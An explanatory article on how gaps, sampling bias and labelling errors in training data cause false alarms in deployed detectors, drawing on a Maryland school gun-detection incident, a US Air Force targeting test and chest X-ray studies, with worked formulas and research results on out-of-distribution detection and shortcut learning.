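# False alarms in deployed AI detectors: how gaps, bias and labelling errors in the data cause them

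## How an automated detector is built and where errors enter

An automated detector is a computer system that scores each input for signs of a target and raises an alert when the score is high enough. Schools use detectors to find guns, police forces to find the faces of wanted people, hospitals to catch sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), banks to catch fraud and armed forces to spot missiles. Most detectors learn to recognise the target from examples that people have collected and labelled. If those examples have gaps, a skewed mix or wrong labels, the detector can give something harmless a high score and raise a false alarm.

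In October 2025, gun-detection software at Kenwood High School in Maryland raised an alert over a student with a bag of crisps. Police then drew guns on a group of students and detained four teenagers, according to CBS News Baltimore's *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*.

### From the camera to the police

A bag of crisps can lead to a police response in seven steps: a sensor records it, software extracts features, a model computes a score, the score passes a threshold, the system sends an alert, someone reviews the alert, and police respond. Errors can enter at any step.

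The sensor is an ordinary security camera, which records the scene as a grid of pixels. This step can lose much of the detail that distinguishes a gun from a phone. *Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists several reasons the task is hard, including poor video quality, the small size of guns in the frame, changing light, the similarity of guns to other objects, and a shortage of labelled training video.

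The software uses the pixels to compute features, which are measurable patterns such as an outline or the position of a hand relative to a body. Engineers once wrote the rules for these patterns by hand, but today's neural networks learn them in training. Omnilert, the Virginia company behind the Kenwood system, has published a rough outline of its method, in which the software finds the shape of a body and then searches for a firearm near it. The software also identifies phones, hand tools and office objects to reduce the risk of mistaking them for guns.

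The network turns the features into a score, usually between 0 and 1, which people tend to read as a probability. *What is Omnilert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports the students' allegation that the software put the probability of a firearm at 90%. Whoever configures the system sets a threshold, and only scores above it raise an alert. Omnilert told WMAR-2 News (*Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*) that it built the system "to send anything that could be a firearm to trained people for review", because a missed gun is the worst outcome. A designer with that priority has reason to set the threshold low and accept more false alarms.

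Some systems check a high score on a single video frame before raising an alert. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (Dumitru and Spînu, 2026) describes an openly documented system that detects weapons and fire, among other things. Because object detectors occasionally make high-confidence errors on single frames, the software waits for agreement across several frames. For fire and smoke, where clouds, steam and grey surfaces can trigger false detections, this confirmation and a series of filters together cut the false-alarm rate from 52% to 4%. *Distributed Intelligent Video Surveillance for Early Armed Robbery Detection* (Fernandez-Testa and Salcedo, 2024) adds a second network instead. A device at the camera detects a weapon and sends a run of frames to a server, where the second network classifies the scene as a robbery or a normal situation.

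Omnilert's monitoring staff review the alerts that pass the threshold and forward some of them to the school district. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the district's safety staff then validate or cancel each one, and validated alerts go to the police. Omnilert logs dismissed alerts and uses them to improve the system, so a reviewer's verdict, even a mistaken one, can affect the next version of the detector.

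### How examples become scores

Supervised training begins with examples that already carry an answer. For a camera gun detector, each example might be a short clip, with the label 1 if an annotator saw a gun in it and 0 if not. The network starts with arbitrary internal settings and gives every clip a score *s*. A formula called the loss then turns the gap between the score and the label *y* into a penalty. A common choice is

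$$\text{loss} = -y\ln s-(1-y)\ln(1-s).$$

A harmless clip correctly labelled 0 has a loss of 0.11 if its score is 0.1, and 2.30 if its score is 0.9. The training program adjusts the settings in whatever direction lowers the average loss over all the clips, and repeats this many thousands of times.

This procedure explains a good deal about confident mistakes. Take a group of clips that the network cannot tell apart, say blurred figures with a dark oblong object at the hip, and let *p* be the share of them with the label 1. The average loss for the group is

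$$-p\ln s-(1-p)\ln(1-s),$$

which is smallest when *s* = *p*. Training therefore pulls the score towards the share of guns among similar clips in the collection. If 80% of those blurred figures carry the label "gun", the score drifts towards 0.8, whatever the share may be in a school corridor. (Real networks carry lessons over from one group to another and can memorise single clips, so the rule is only approximate.)

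Developers usually divide their labelled examples into three sets:

- The training set determines the network's settings.
- The calibration set, which plays no part in that fitting, serves to choose the threshold or to adjust the scores, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.
- The test set stays aside until the end and supplies the error rates that the developer reports.

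Keeping the training, validation and test sets separate shows whether a network has only memorised its training clips. It gives much less protection when all three sets come from the same faulty collection, because the test data then contain the same fault.

### Counting right and wrong answers

A detector can produce four outcomes. A hit is an alert on a real target, and a miss is a real target without an alert. A false alarm, or false positive, is an alert on a harmless input. Correct silence, meaning no alert on a harmless input, is by far the most common outcome in everyday use and the least visible. The table gives counts for an invented example in which developers tested a camera-based gun detector on 10,000 clips.

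| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gun in the clip | 900 hits | 100 misses | 1,000 |
| No gun in the clip | 90 false alarms | 8,910 correct silences | 9,000 |
| Total | 990 | 9,010 | 10,000 |

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that raise an alert, here 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 900 out of 990, or about 91%. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are real targets. The base rate is 10% in this test but would be tiny on a school's cameras, so precision would be much lower there even if the false-alarm rate stayed at 1%.

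Public debate about detectors often confuses these measures. The Kenwood students allege that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives, which is a claim about precision. It rests on a finding by Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, as Matthews reports, that fewer than 1% of the alerts forwarded to the district required police notification. That finding doesn't show that the rest were false positives, because some involved replica weapons or objects that did merit a closer look. Precision also depends on the stage at which alerts are counted. According to the same investigation, Omnilert's monitoring had already filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. If both figures cover the same period, fewer than 4 in every 10,000 initial flags required police notification.

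Confidence is the probability or score that the detector attaches to a single answer. It need not match how often such answers are right. The invented detector could give each of its 90 false alarms a confidence of 99%, and the numbers in the table would stay the same.

### Three faults in the data

A coverage gap is a kind of situation that occurs in use but is absent, or almost absent, from the training data. Suppose nobody filmed musical instruments for the invented gun detector. The average loss then includes no penalty for giving a clarinet a high score, so the score depends on the features a clarinet shares with the training clips. A clarinet in someone's hands is a dark, straight tube, much like a rifle barrel, so it may score high.

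Sampling bias is a systematic difference between the examples people collected and the cases the detector processes in use. For example, developers searching for footage of guns might collect 800 clips of a pistol at the hip and 200 of a phone in the same position. The clips cover both situations and every label is correct, but on blurred footage, where the two objects look alike, training pulls the score towards 0.8, the proportion of pistols in the clips. In a corridor where the detector is used, nearly every such object is a phone.

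A label error is an example marked with the wrong answer, such as a phone in a grainy frame that an annotator has labelled as a pistol. The loss is then higher for a low score on that clip than for a high one, so training pushes the score up. One such error among thousands of clips will usually have little effect, but repeated errors of the same kind have more. If annotators mark 300 out of 1,000 grainy phones as guns, training pulls the score for grainy phones towards 0.3, when the correct labels would pull it towards 0.

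Gaps, bias and labelling errors in the data are all accidental. Attackers can also cause errors deliberately, either by planting corrupt examples in the training data (data poisoning) or by crafting inputs that deceive a detector even when its training data is sound (adversarial inputs).

For false alarms, the harmless examples in the training data matter as much as the targets, but vendors tend to describe mainly the targets. ZeroEyes, a Pennsylvania company with a similar product, trained its software on images of more than 100 types of firearm, according to Jacobs in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*. That figure does not show how many umbrellas or clarinets the training data contained. Omnilert claims in a press release that it trains on real security-camera footage and that competitors' synthetic images lead to more false positives. The second claim is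 plausible, since artificial scenes are a biased sample of real ones, but the release gives no false-alarm rates for either approach. Dumitru and Spînu are more specific about the data for their weapon detector. They merged two dissimilar public collections, relabelled all weapons as a single class, and kept images without weapons as negative examples to suppress false positives.

### Three grades of evidence

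A researcher can show that a data fault causes false alarms with a controlled experiment that changes one thing in the training data, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results after retraining. For the invented detector, the researcher would train one version with clips of musical instruments and one without, then count false alarms on the same test clips. If the counts differ by more than they do between repeated training runs, the instrument clips are the cause. Dumitru and Spînu's drop from 52% to 4% also comes from a before-and-after comparison, but the change was to filter the detector's output. It shows that a later step can suppress errors without any change to the training data. The weakness of experiments is that researchers mostly use public data and their own models, and a commercial product may behave differently.

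An audit examines a system in actual use. The Maryland investigation is an example, and its counts of filtered and forwarded alerts show the workload of a real deployment better than a laboratory test could. An audit can establish how often errors occur and whom they affect, but auditors can trace those errors to the data only if they can inspect the data or test the detector systematically. The findings also cover only what the audit's method tests. The Baltimore Banner reports the inspector general's conclusion that the software "did not show any bias" because it considers a moving object and takes no account of race or gender. That reason concerns the software's design. Comparing false-alarm rates between groups of students would be a different test, since a detector that receives no information about race can still make more errors on one group than on another.

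Few audits of this kind exist for gun detection. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, said in Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint, but nobody yet knows how successful they are in the real world.

An incident report on a single event proves that the error can happen and often describes what followed, but it seldom identifies the underlying fault. At Kenwood, even what triggered the alert in the image is disputed. The Baltimore Banner reports that the inspector general attributed the alert to the position and angle of the student's hand, while a company spokesperson cited the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. Either account is consistent with a coverage gap (too few shiny packets in evening light), a biased sample (too many of the hands at hip level holding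 guns) or a batch of wrong labels on similar frames.

The alert could also have occurred without any fault in the data. Even a perfectly calibrated detector is wrong in one of every ten answers it gives with 90% confidence, so a single error at that score, if the students' figure is right, does not show that the score was misleading. A low threshold would send many false alarms to the reviewers by design. Publicized incidents are also not a fair sample of errors. The county's staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and this one became known because police officers arrived with guns drawn.

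A coverage gap could explain why ZeroEyes' software flagged a clarinet at a middle school in Oviedo, Florida. The student's pose may have contributed as much as the instrument if the student was holding it like a rifle. In her message to parents after the lockdown, which Jacobs quotes, the principal warned of the dangers of pretending to have a weapon on campus. Testing these explanations would require the training clips, the original footage and a chance to retrain the network, and ZeroEyes has published little even about how often its alerts are wrong.

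## Situations missing from the training data

A detector can be most confident about inputs unlike anything in its training data. A gun detector, for example, learns to tell guns from harmless objects in a collection of video clips. It can do this well without any record of which objects the clips contained, so its confidence may not fall when a new kind of object appears on camera.

An invented detector with a single feature shows the effect. Let *x* be the length of a dark object in someone's hand, in units of 10 cm. Objects in the training clips are up to 30 cm long, the shorter ones mostly keys and phones and the longer ones mostly pistols. After training, the detector computes a raw score

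$$s = 2x-3,$$

which can be any number, and the logistic function turns it into a confidence between 0 and 1 that the object is a gun:

$$\sigma(s)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

The boundary between the two classes is at 15 cm, where *s* = 0 and the confidence is 50%. Within the training range, the confidence looks reasonable, rising from about 5% for the shortest objects to 95% for the longest. But if someone walks past with a metre-long umbrella, *x* = 10 and *s* = 17, so the confidence is above 99.9999%, higher than for any pistol in the training clips.

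Every extra 10 cm adds 2 to the raw score and multiplies the odds that the object is a gun by about 7.4, without limit. The formula calculates confidence from an input's distance from the boundary and does not include the range of the training data. Training on umbrellas labelled "harmless" would have exposed the fault, because no formula of this form can score keys low, pistols high and umbrellas low again. The developers would have had to add another feature.

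### Confidence far from the training data

Real networks use thousands of features, but the many built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) extrapolate in much the same way. A ReLU leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of these units divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Inside each region, the raw score for every class is a linear formula like 2*x* − 3, but with many more variables.

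Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this structure to prove that the confidence of such networks approaches 100% far from the data. Take any input *x* and multiply it by a growing number α, so that it moves outward along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so the ray can't come back to one it has left, and after some point it stays in a single region for good. There the raw score for class *k* is

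$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,(v_k\cdot x)+a_k,$$

where *v* and *a* are constants of the region. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of all the others, and its lead grows in proportion to α. The softmax function, which extends the logistic function to several classes, converts the raw scores into confidences:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_r e^{f_r}}.$$

As the lead grows, the confidence in the leading class tends to 1.

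The theorem requires that no two classes have identical slopes in a region, since they would then never separate. Hein and colleagues consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate this condition. The result holds for almost every direction, and any exceptions have zero probability of being chosen at random. It covers networks with ReLU or the similar "leaky" ReLU units and the usual convolutional, residual and pooling layers, but not transformers, which many newer vision systems use. The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but pixel values can't, because each pixel has a maximum brightness.

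The theorem therefore does not directly apply to camera images, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They multiplied images of random noise by α until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the median α was 8.1. They then forced the pixel values back into the valid range. Four networks with ordinary training were still more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of the resulting images.

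High confidence far from the training data does not always cause a false alarm, because the detector may be confident that there is "no gun". That would be correct for an umbrella but would miss an unfamiliar weapon. Some models that learn from examples also avoid this overconfidence. Hein and colleagues also proved that radial basis function networks, which score an input by its distance from stored examples, assign nearly equal confidence to all classes when the input is far from those examples.

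Some years before the proof, researchers had found that networks could give confident answers to meaningless images. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random images, changed them at random and kept the versions a network scored highest, hoping to produce recognisable pictures. Within 50 rounds, a network trained on handwritten digits classified images that looked nothing like digits as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A second network, AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with noise. Its median confidence was about 22% for noise images and 88% for images built from regular patterns.

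Many of these patterns contained some features of the class assigned to them. One "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and a "starfish" combined the blue of water with the animal's orange. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a classifier needs only the features that distinguish one class from the others, and that the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the one its training examples occupy. They searched for such images deliberately, so their results show that the errors exist but are weak evidence of how often a camera would capture such an image by chance.

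However, an accidental version is easy to produce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with about 95% accuracy. When they gave it photographs of dogs, the features it computed overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because nothing in its training had required it to separate the two. This is probably a better model of the clarinet alert than the ReLU theorem is, because a clarinet is closer to a gun than amplified noise is to a photograph.

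### Look-alikes, conditions and categories

Harmless look-alikes share the features a detector uses to recognise its target. Jacobs says that backpacks, musical instruments and sports equipment can resemble a firearm in outline, although the article has no evidence about which of them were missing from ZeroEyes' training data. The correct label for such objects already exists, and the training data lacks only examples of them.

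Sometimes the training data includes the right objects but not the conditions in which the detector is used. Images of a phone in a hand are common in training data, but the same phone at dusk, in the rain or from directly overhead may produce quite different features. Researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the appearance changes while the correct label stays the same.

A whole category can also be missing, which researchers call a semantic shift. The consequences depend partly on which answers the system can give. A gun detector can still correctly classify a deer as "no gun", but a recogniser that must choose between five types of missile launcher has no correct answer for a combine harvester, and its confidences must still add up to 100%. The consequences also depend on how similar the new category is to the familiar ones. *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes the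 standard distinction between "near" cases, which are unseen classes similar in meaning to the familiar ones, and "far" cases, such as handwritten digits for a network trained on photographs. Harmless look-alikes are near cases, and most of the repairs work worst on them.

A US Air Force test illustrates the problem of missing conditions. In 2021 Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the service's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first worked with a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then received data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy with the second sensor was about 25%, but Simpson said, "It was confident that it was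 right 90 percent of the time".

At that level of confidence, about 10 answers in 100 should have been wrong, but about 75 were. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, said in the same article that a recogniser becomes brittle when its data contain too many examples from one vantage point and too few from other angles, distances and conditions.

That explanation fits, but Simpson's remarks are weak evidence for it. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test could not isolate the effect of the angle. The 25% accuracy figure also does not separate false alarms from misses. Military Times has since described the figure as accuracy "in real conditions", but the original article describes a test of an experimental program.

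Armed forces can't easily fill gaps in their training data. A driverless-car company can send out vehicles to film more pedestrians and streetlights, but pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are much harder to get. An archive may hold a lot of overhead imagery and very little else.

### Adding the missing examples

The obvious fix is to collect examples of the missing situations, label them correctly and retrain the detector. This should help with the added situations, but how far the benefit spreads to others is uncertain. Li and colleagues tested this with a network that had to recognise keyboards and porcupines and assign anything else to an extra class. They used cups and skyscrapers as the training examples for the extra class. The network then correctly assigned bottles and cans to it, since they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. By analogy,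 training a gun detector on clips of umbrellas might teach it to ignore walking sticks but do little to prevent false alarms from clarinets.

Nguyen and colleagues had obtained similarly mixed results with their unrecognisable images. They retrained the photograph network with 9,000 of these images as a separate class, about seven times the size of an ordinary class. When they repeated the search for fooling images, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The same method failed on handwritten digits. After 15 rounds of retraining, when fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, the search still produced new ones that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. The researchers suspected that computer-generated patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. If so, adding harmless examples helps least when they look most like the target.

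Hein and colleagues measured this limit more directly. They trained networks on both photographs and noise images, and penalised confident answers to the noise. A stronger version also searched images near each noise image for the most confident answer and penalised that. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, average confidence on noise fell from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Its average confidence on photographs of house numbers fell from 80% to 26%. On CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs of other kinds of object, it stayed at 76.4%.

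Developers can apply the same penalty to real images of unrelated things, a method called outlier exposure. The training loss then has two parts:

$$L=L_{\text{familiar}}+\lambda L_{\text{outlier}}.$$

The first part penalises wrong answers on the ordinary examples, the second penalises any departure from equal confidence on the outliers, and λ sets the balance between them. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved the recognition of unseen categories on most of their tests, but it reduced accuracy by more than 10% on familiar objects under changed conditions. A developer who uses it for unknown objects may therefore make the detector worse in rain or poor light.

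Developers usually turn to synthetic data where real examples are scarce, because they can generate images of a missile or a pistol from many angles and in any weather. The cases described so far offer only weak evidence of its effect on false alarms. The article about the Air Force program mentions synthetic training data but gives no measurements, and Omnilert gives none to support its criticism of competitors' synthetic images. Even with better graphics, developers must think of an object, such as a clarinet, before they can generate images of it.

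### Testing whether an input is familiar

No training set can cover every situation, so researchers have tried to build systems that detect when an input is unlike the training data. They call this out-of-distribution detection. Most methods leave the trained network unchanged and compute a familiarity score from its internal values or output. If the score is below a threshold, the system treats the input as unfamiliar.

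The simplest choice is the maximum softmax score, the confidence in the leading class. Its weakness follows from the umbrella example, in which the unfamiliar object had the highest confidence of all. An alternative, the energy score, uses the overall size of the raw scores:

$$\log\sum_k e^{f_k}.$$

(Strictly, the energy is the negative of this quantity.) Suppose one input has raw scores of 10 and 2, and another has 3 and −5. The higher score leads by 8 in both cases, so both inputs have a maximum softmax score of 99.97%. The energy formula gives about 10 for the first and 3 for the second, so a threshold between those values would separate them. But if the largest raw score keeps growing as inputs move outward along a ray, as it can in a ReLU network, more remote inputs will also score as more familiar under the energy formula.

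Feature distance works one step earlier in the network. The developer records the average features μ of each class in the training data, along with a matrix Σ that describes how the features vary. For a new input with features *e*, the squared Mahalanobis distance to class *c* is

$$d_c^2=(e-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(e-\mu_c).$$

The matrix gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training examples vary a lot. An input far from every class average is probably unfamiliar. A related method, *k*-nearest neighbours, measures an input's distance to the closest individual training examples.

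Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures the right thing. Low confidence means that the network's output does not clearly favour one label, which can happen with an ordinary photograph that contains two objects. They found that such photographs were hard to distinguish from photographs of unfamiliar classes. They measured performance with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image is rated as more familiar than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the confidence-based scores reached only about 0.6. Feature distance has a different weakness. In their aeroplane, cat and truck experiment, the dogs' features coincided with those of cats, so the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

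They also estimated how much a better formula could help. They trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which developers of a real system can't do because they don't know what unfamiliar images it will encounter. Even with features from a very large network trained on images from across the internet, this classifier's AUROC was below 0.95 on a difficult set of unseen classes, where 1 is perfect. Choosing the most useful features for each set improved the Mahalanobis method by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best choice for one set made results worse on others.

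*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest measurements for near cases. ImageNet-1k is a widely used collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with some incorrect labels. The researchers looked for photographs that show something outside all 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb (a small fish) labelled "electric ray". Annotators compared each candidate with the most similar classes and agreed that 655 images belonged to none of the 1,000. People had once accepted each of these images as a member of a class, so they make good look-alikes.

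Rozumnyi and colleagues set each threshold so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the share of unfamiliar images that also passed. Researchers in their field call this share a false-positive rate, but it is not the same as a gun detector's false-alarm rate, because an image that passes only goes on to the classifier, which may or may not give a harmful answer. The table shows results for an older network, ResNet50, and two much larger recent ones.

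| Familiarity score | ResNet50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum softmax | 85.8% | 70.5% | 80.2% |
| Energy | 88.9% | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| *k*-nearest neighbours | 91.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.0% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Refined Mahalanobis distance | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |

The 64.4% in the last row is the best result from any combination of eight classifiers and 21 scores, so nearly two-thirds of the unfamiliar images still passed. The comparison favours the scores, because a developer could not know in advance which of the 21 would work best.

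Results depend heavily on how close the unfamiliar images are to the training classes. With the best score for each test, EVA02-L accepted 1.2% of a set of plant photographs and 16.9% of NINCO, an earlier benchmark whose creators had checked for mislabelled images. The Fi-ImageNet images are unusually hard, so 65% is not an estimate of the rate for a school camera. But the results show that a model's good performance on plants is not evidence that it will perform well on look-alikes.

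Another approach uses networks that match images with text. The developer gives the network the names of the familiar classes and a list of other things, and the system flags an image that matches the other things more closely. Without such a list, eight of these networks accepted an average of 77.8% of the Fi-ImageNet images, even with the best score for each network. A list drawn from a general dictionary reduced the figure to 74.6%, and a list of 20 close relatives of every familiar class, suggested by a language model, reduced it to 58.6%. The best single result with any practical list was about 51%.

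When Rozumnyi and colleagues then supplied the correct names of the unfamiliar objects, the average fell to 13.8%. The networks could therefore distinguish most of the look-alikes, but only if someone had named them beforehand. A list of words can thus have the same coverage gap as a collection of images. No one kind of list suited every case. On the plant photographs, the dictionary list let through 1.2% and the list of close relatives let through 40.4%.

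Two other approaches, ensembles and generative models, also have problems. An ensemble combines several networks in the hope that they will disagree about unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the confidences of three different networks and still produced fooling images for 231 of 1,000 classes with at least 90% confidence. Generative models estimate how probable an input is under the training data, but that probability alone cannot show whether the input came from somewhere else. That also depends on how probable the input is under the alternative, which nobody has specified. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, detection of unfamiliar images improved steadily as they made the model of familiar images worse.

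### Declining to answer

A system that finds an input unfamiliar can abstain, giving no answer and passing the case to another sensor or a person. Hein and colleagues give the example of a doctor who checks a diagnosis. Abstention changes what happens after the familiarity test but can't make the test more accurate. A system that abstains only when its confidence is low will still misclassify the metre-long umbrella, because it is confident about that answer. Hein and colleagues make the same point about confident answers on inputs far from the training data. They add that temperature scaling, a calibration method that divides all raw scores by a constant, doesn't catch these inputs either.

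Suppose a system processes 10,000 familiar clips and 100 clips of harmless look-alikes, and its familiarity test performs as well as the best classifier did on the Fi-ImageNet images. It would set aside 500 of the familiar clips and about 36 of the look-alikes, leaving 64 look-alikes for the detector to score. A stricter threshold would set aside more look-alikes, but also more familiar clips, including some with real guns.

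Abstention is even less suitable for conditions missing from the training data. Dusk or heavy rain alters every clip from a camera, so a test that responded to the change could set aside a whole evening's footage. Li and colleagues argue that users facing such mild changes may prefer a system that keeps working. Developers already design networks to give the same answer when an object moves within the frame or its appearance changes slightly. The better they succeed, the harder it is for a familiarity test to detect changed conditions from the network's answers.

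## Unrepresentative samples and misleading cues

Sampling bias can turn an irrelevant feature of a scene into evidence of a threat. Suppose the developers of a weapon detector collect 1,000 threat images, mostly from police footage shot at night, and 1,000 harmless images, mostly taken in offices during the day. Darkness appears in 90% of the threat images and 10% of the harmless ones. Every label is correct and both classes include some day and night images, but in this dataset darkness is strong evidence of a threat.

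Bayes' rule gives the strength of that evidence. It multiplies the odds from everything else in the image by a ratio: how common darkness is among threats, divided by how common it is among harmless images. Take a folded umbrella whose shape alone gives odds of 1 to 5 that it is a weapon, or a probability of about 17%. At night the odds become

$$\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{0.90}{0.10}=\frac{9}{5},$$

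which is a probability of 9/14, or 64%. By day the ratio is 0.10/0.90, and the probability drops to about 2%. (The calculation assumes that shape and darkness are independent within each class.)

If weapons are no more common at night where the detector is used, darkness should not change the odds that an object is a weapon. But with a threshold of 50%, this detector raises an alert at night for any object whose shape alone gives a probability above 10%, while by day the shape must give more than 90%. The same fault therefore causes false alarms at night and missed weapons by day.

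Here, darkness predicts the label in the training data but not in the real world. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut or a spurious correlation.

### Why training prefers easy cues

A network could in principle ignore the darkness and learn the shape of a weapon, but training gives it little reason to. In the simplest detector, the raw score is a weighted sum of features, and each training step changes the weight of feature *j* in proportion to the average of

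$$(y-p)\,x_j,$$

where *y* is the label, *p* is the current confidence and *x<sub>j</sub>* is the feature's value. Before training, *p* is 0.5 for every image. Let darkness be +1 at night and −1 by day, and let a crude shape feature be +1 for "looks like a weapon" and −1 otherwise, with the right answer 60% of the time. The average is 0.4 for darkness and 0.1 for shape, so the weight on darkness at first grows four times as fast.

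The detector also learns the shape more slowly as its error shrinks. Once it gives a night-time threat image a confidence of 90%, the error *y* − *p* has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1, so that image has a fifth of its former effect on every weight. In a deep network the imbalance is probably greater, because an early layer can measure brightness, while a useful description of shape takes many layers. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) cites several studies in which networks learned easier features, such as backgrounds and textures, instead of the object's own features.

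Testing on images from the same collection won't reveal the problem. A detector that used only darkness would classify about 90% of the test images correctly, but only about 50% of images from a place where night images are equally common in both classes.

Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Invisible Shortcuts* with a cue that people can hardly see. They recompressed the photographs in ImageNet-1k with 22 combinations of JPEG settings and assigned one combination to each class of object. Each image received its class's setting with a probability that they varied from 0 to 100%, and otherwise received a random one. As this probability rose, the trained networks became less accurate on the original test photographs, with a marked drop when the correlation between setting and class was strong. But their accuracy rose on test photographs compressed by the same rule as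 the training set. A developer who had only the second test would have concluded that the networks were improving.

Weaker correlations of this kind also occur naturally. In about 40 million captioned photographs from the web, Stojnić and colleagues found that pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand further from the action. They trained networks on three equally large subsets in which the link between subject and camera settings was weaker than usual, typical, or stronger than usual. The stronger the link, the more the camera interfered with recognition of the subject. These experiments measured recognition in general, not false alarms, but they isolate the cause because the researchers controlled the correlation.

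### Chest X-rays

Medical imaging provides the clearest experiments on false alarms, because hospitals differ in both their patients and their equipment. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three US hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University's network. The share labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Judging from the hospital alone, the odds that an X-ray was labelled as pneumonia were therefore about 43 times as high at Mount Sinai as at NIH.

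Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The researchers then trained a pneumonia detector on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai. Its AUROC, which measures how reliably it ranked patients with pneumonia above those without, was 0.931 on new patients from the same two systems and 0.815 on patients in Indiana. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 on the first group.

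Zech and colleagues set a threshold for each test set that would catch about 95% of pneumonia cases. At those thresholds, the detector falsely flagged 29% of patients without pneumonia in the combined test set and 77% in Indiana. It also did much worse when tested separately on each hospital that had supplied its training data, flagging 77% of patients without pneumonia at NIH and 55% at Mount Sinai. The combined figure was lower probably because nearly all the pneumonia cases were at Mount Sinai, so the detector could rate most NIH images as low-risk and still catch 95% of all cases. A hospital that screens only its own patients doesn't get this benefit, because the hospital cue is the same for all of them.

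The hospitals differed in many ways besides prevalence, so these comparisons don't prove that the difference in prevalence caused the problem. To test whether it did, the researchers built five training collections of 20,000 patients each, half from each system, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. The table gives the AUROC of a detector trained on each collection.

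| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | Tested on the same two systems | Tested in Indiana |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The detector trained on the balanced collection did worst on the internal test and best on the Indiana test. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The gap between the two tests is more certain. It was statistically significant for all four unbalanced collections and absent for the balanced one.

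A detector trained for a single hospital could still learn misleading cues, such as which department took the X-ray. At Mount Sinai, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white inverted. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images.

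The early COVID-19 detectors had an even more extreme problem, because developers often took all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical detector. Its 408 positive images came from an online collection of figures from scientific papers and other web sources, and its negative images came from the NIH. When they tested it on images from Valencia, Spain, its predictive performance fell by half. A detector trained on the Valencia images also did well on its own test set and poorly on the first detector's, even though its positive and negative examples came from the same region.

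DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better, so excess capacity was not the cause. Another possibility was that the web collection contained mainly patients with obvious lung damage, while the Spanish positives included patients with normal-looking lungs. However, the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease.

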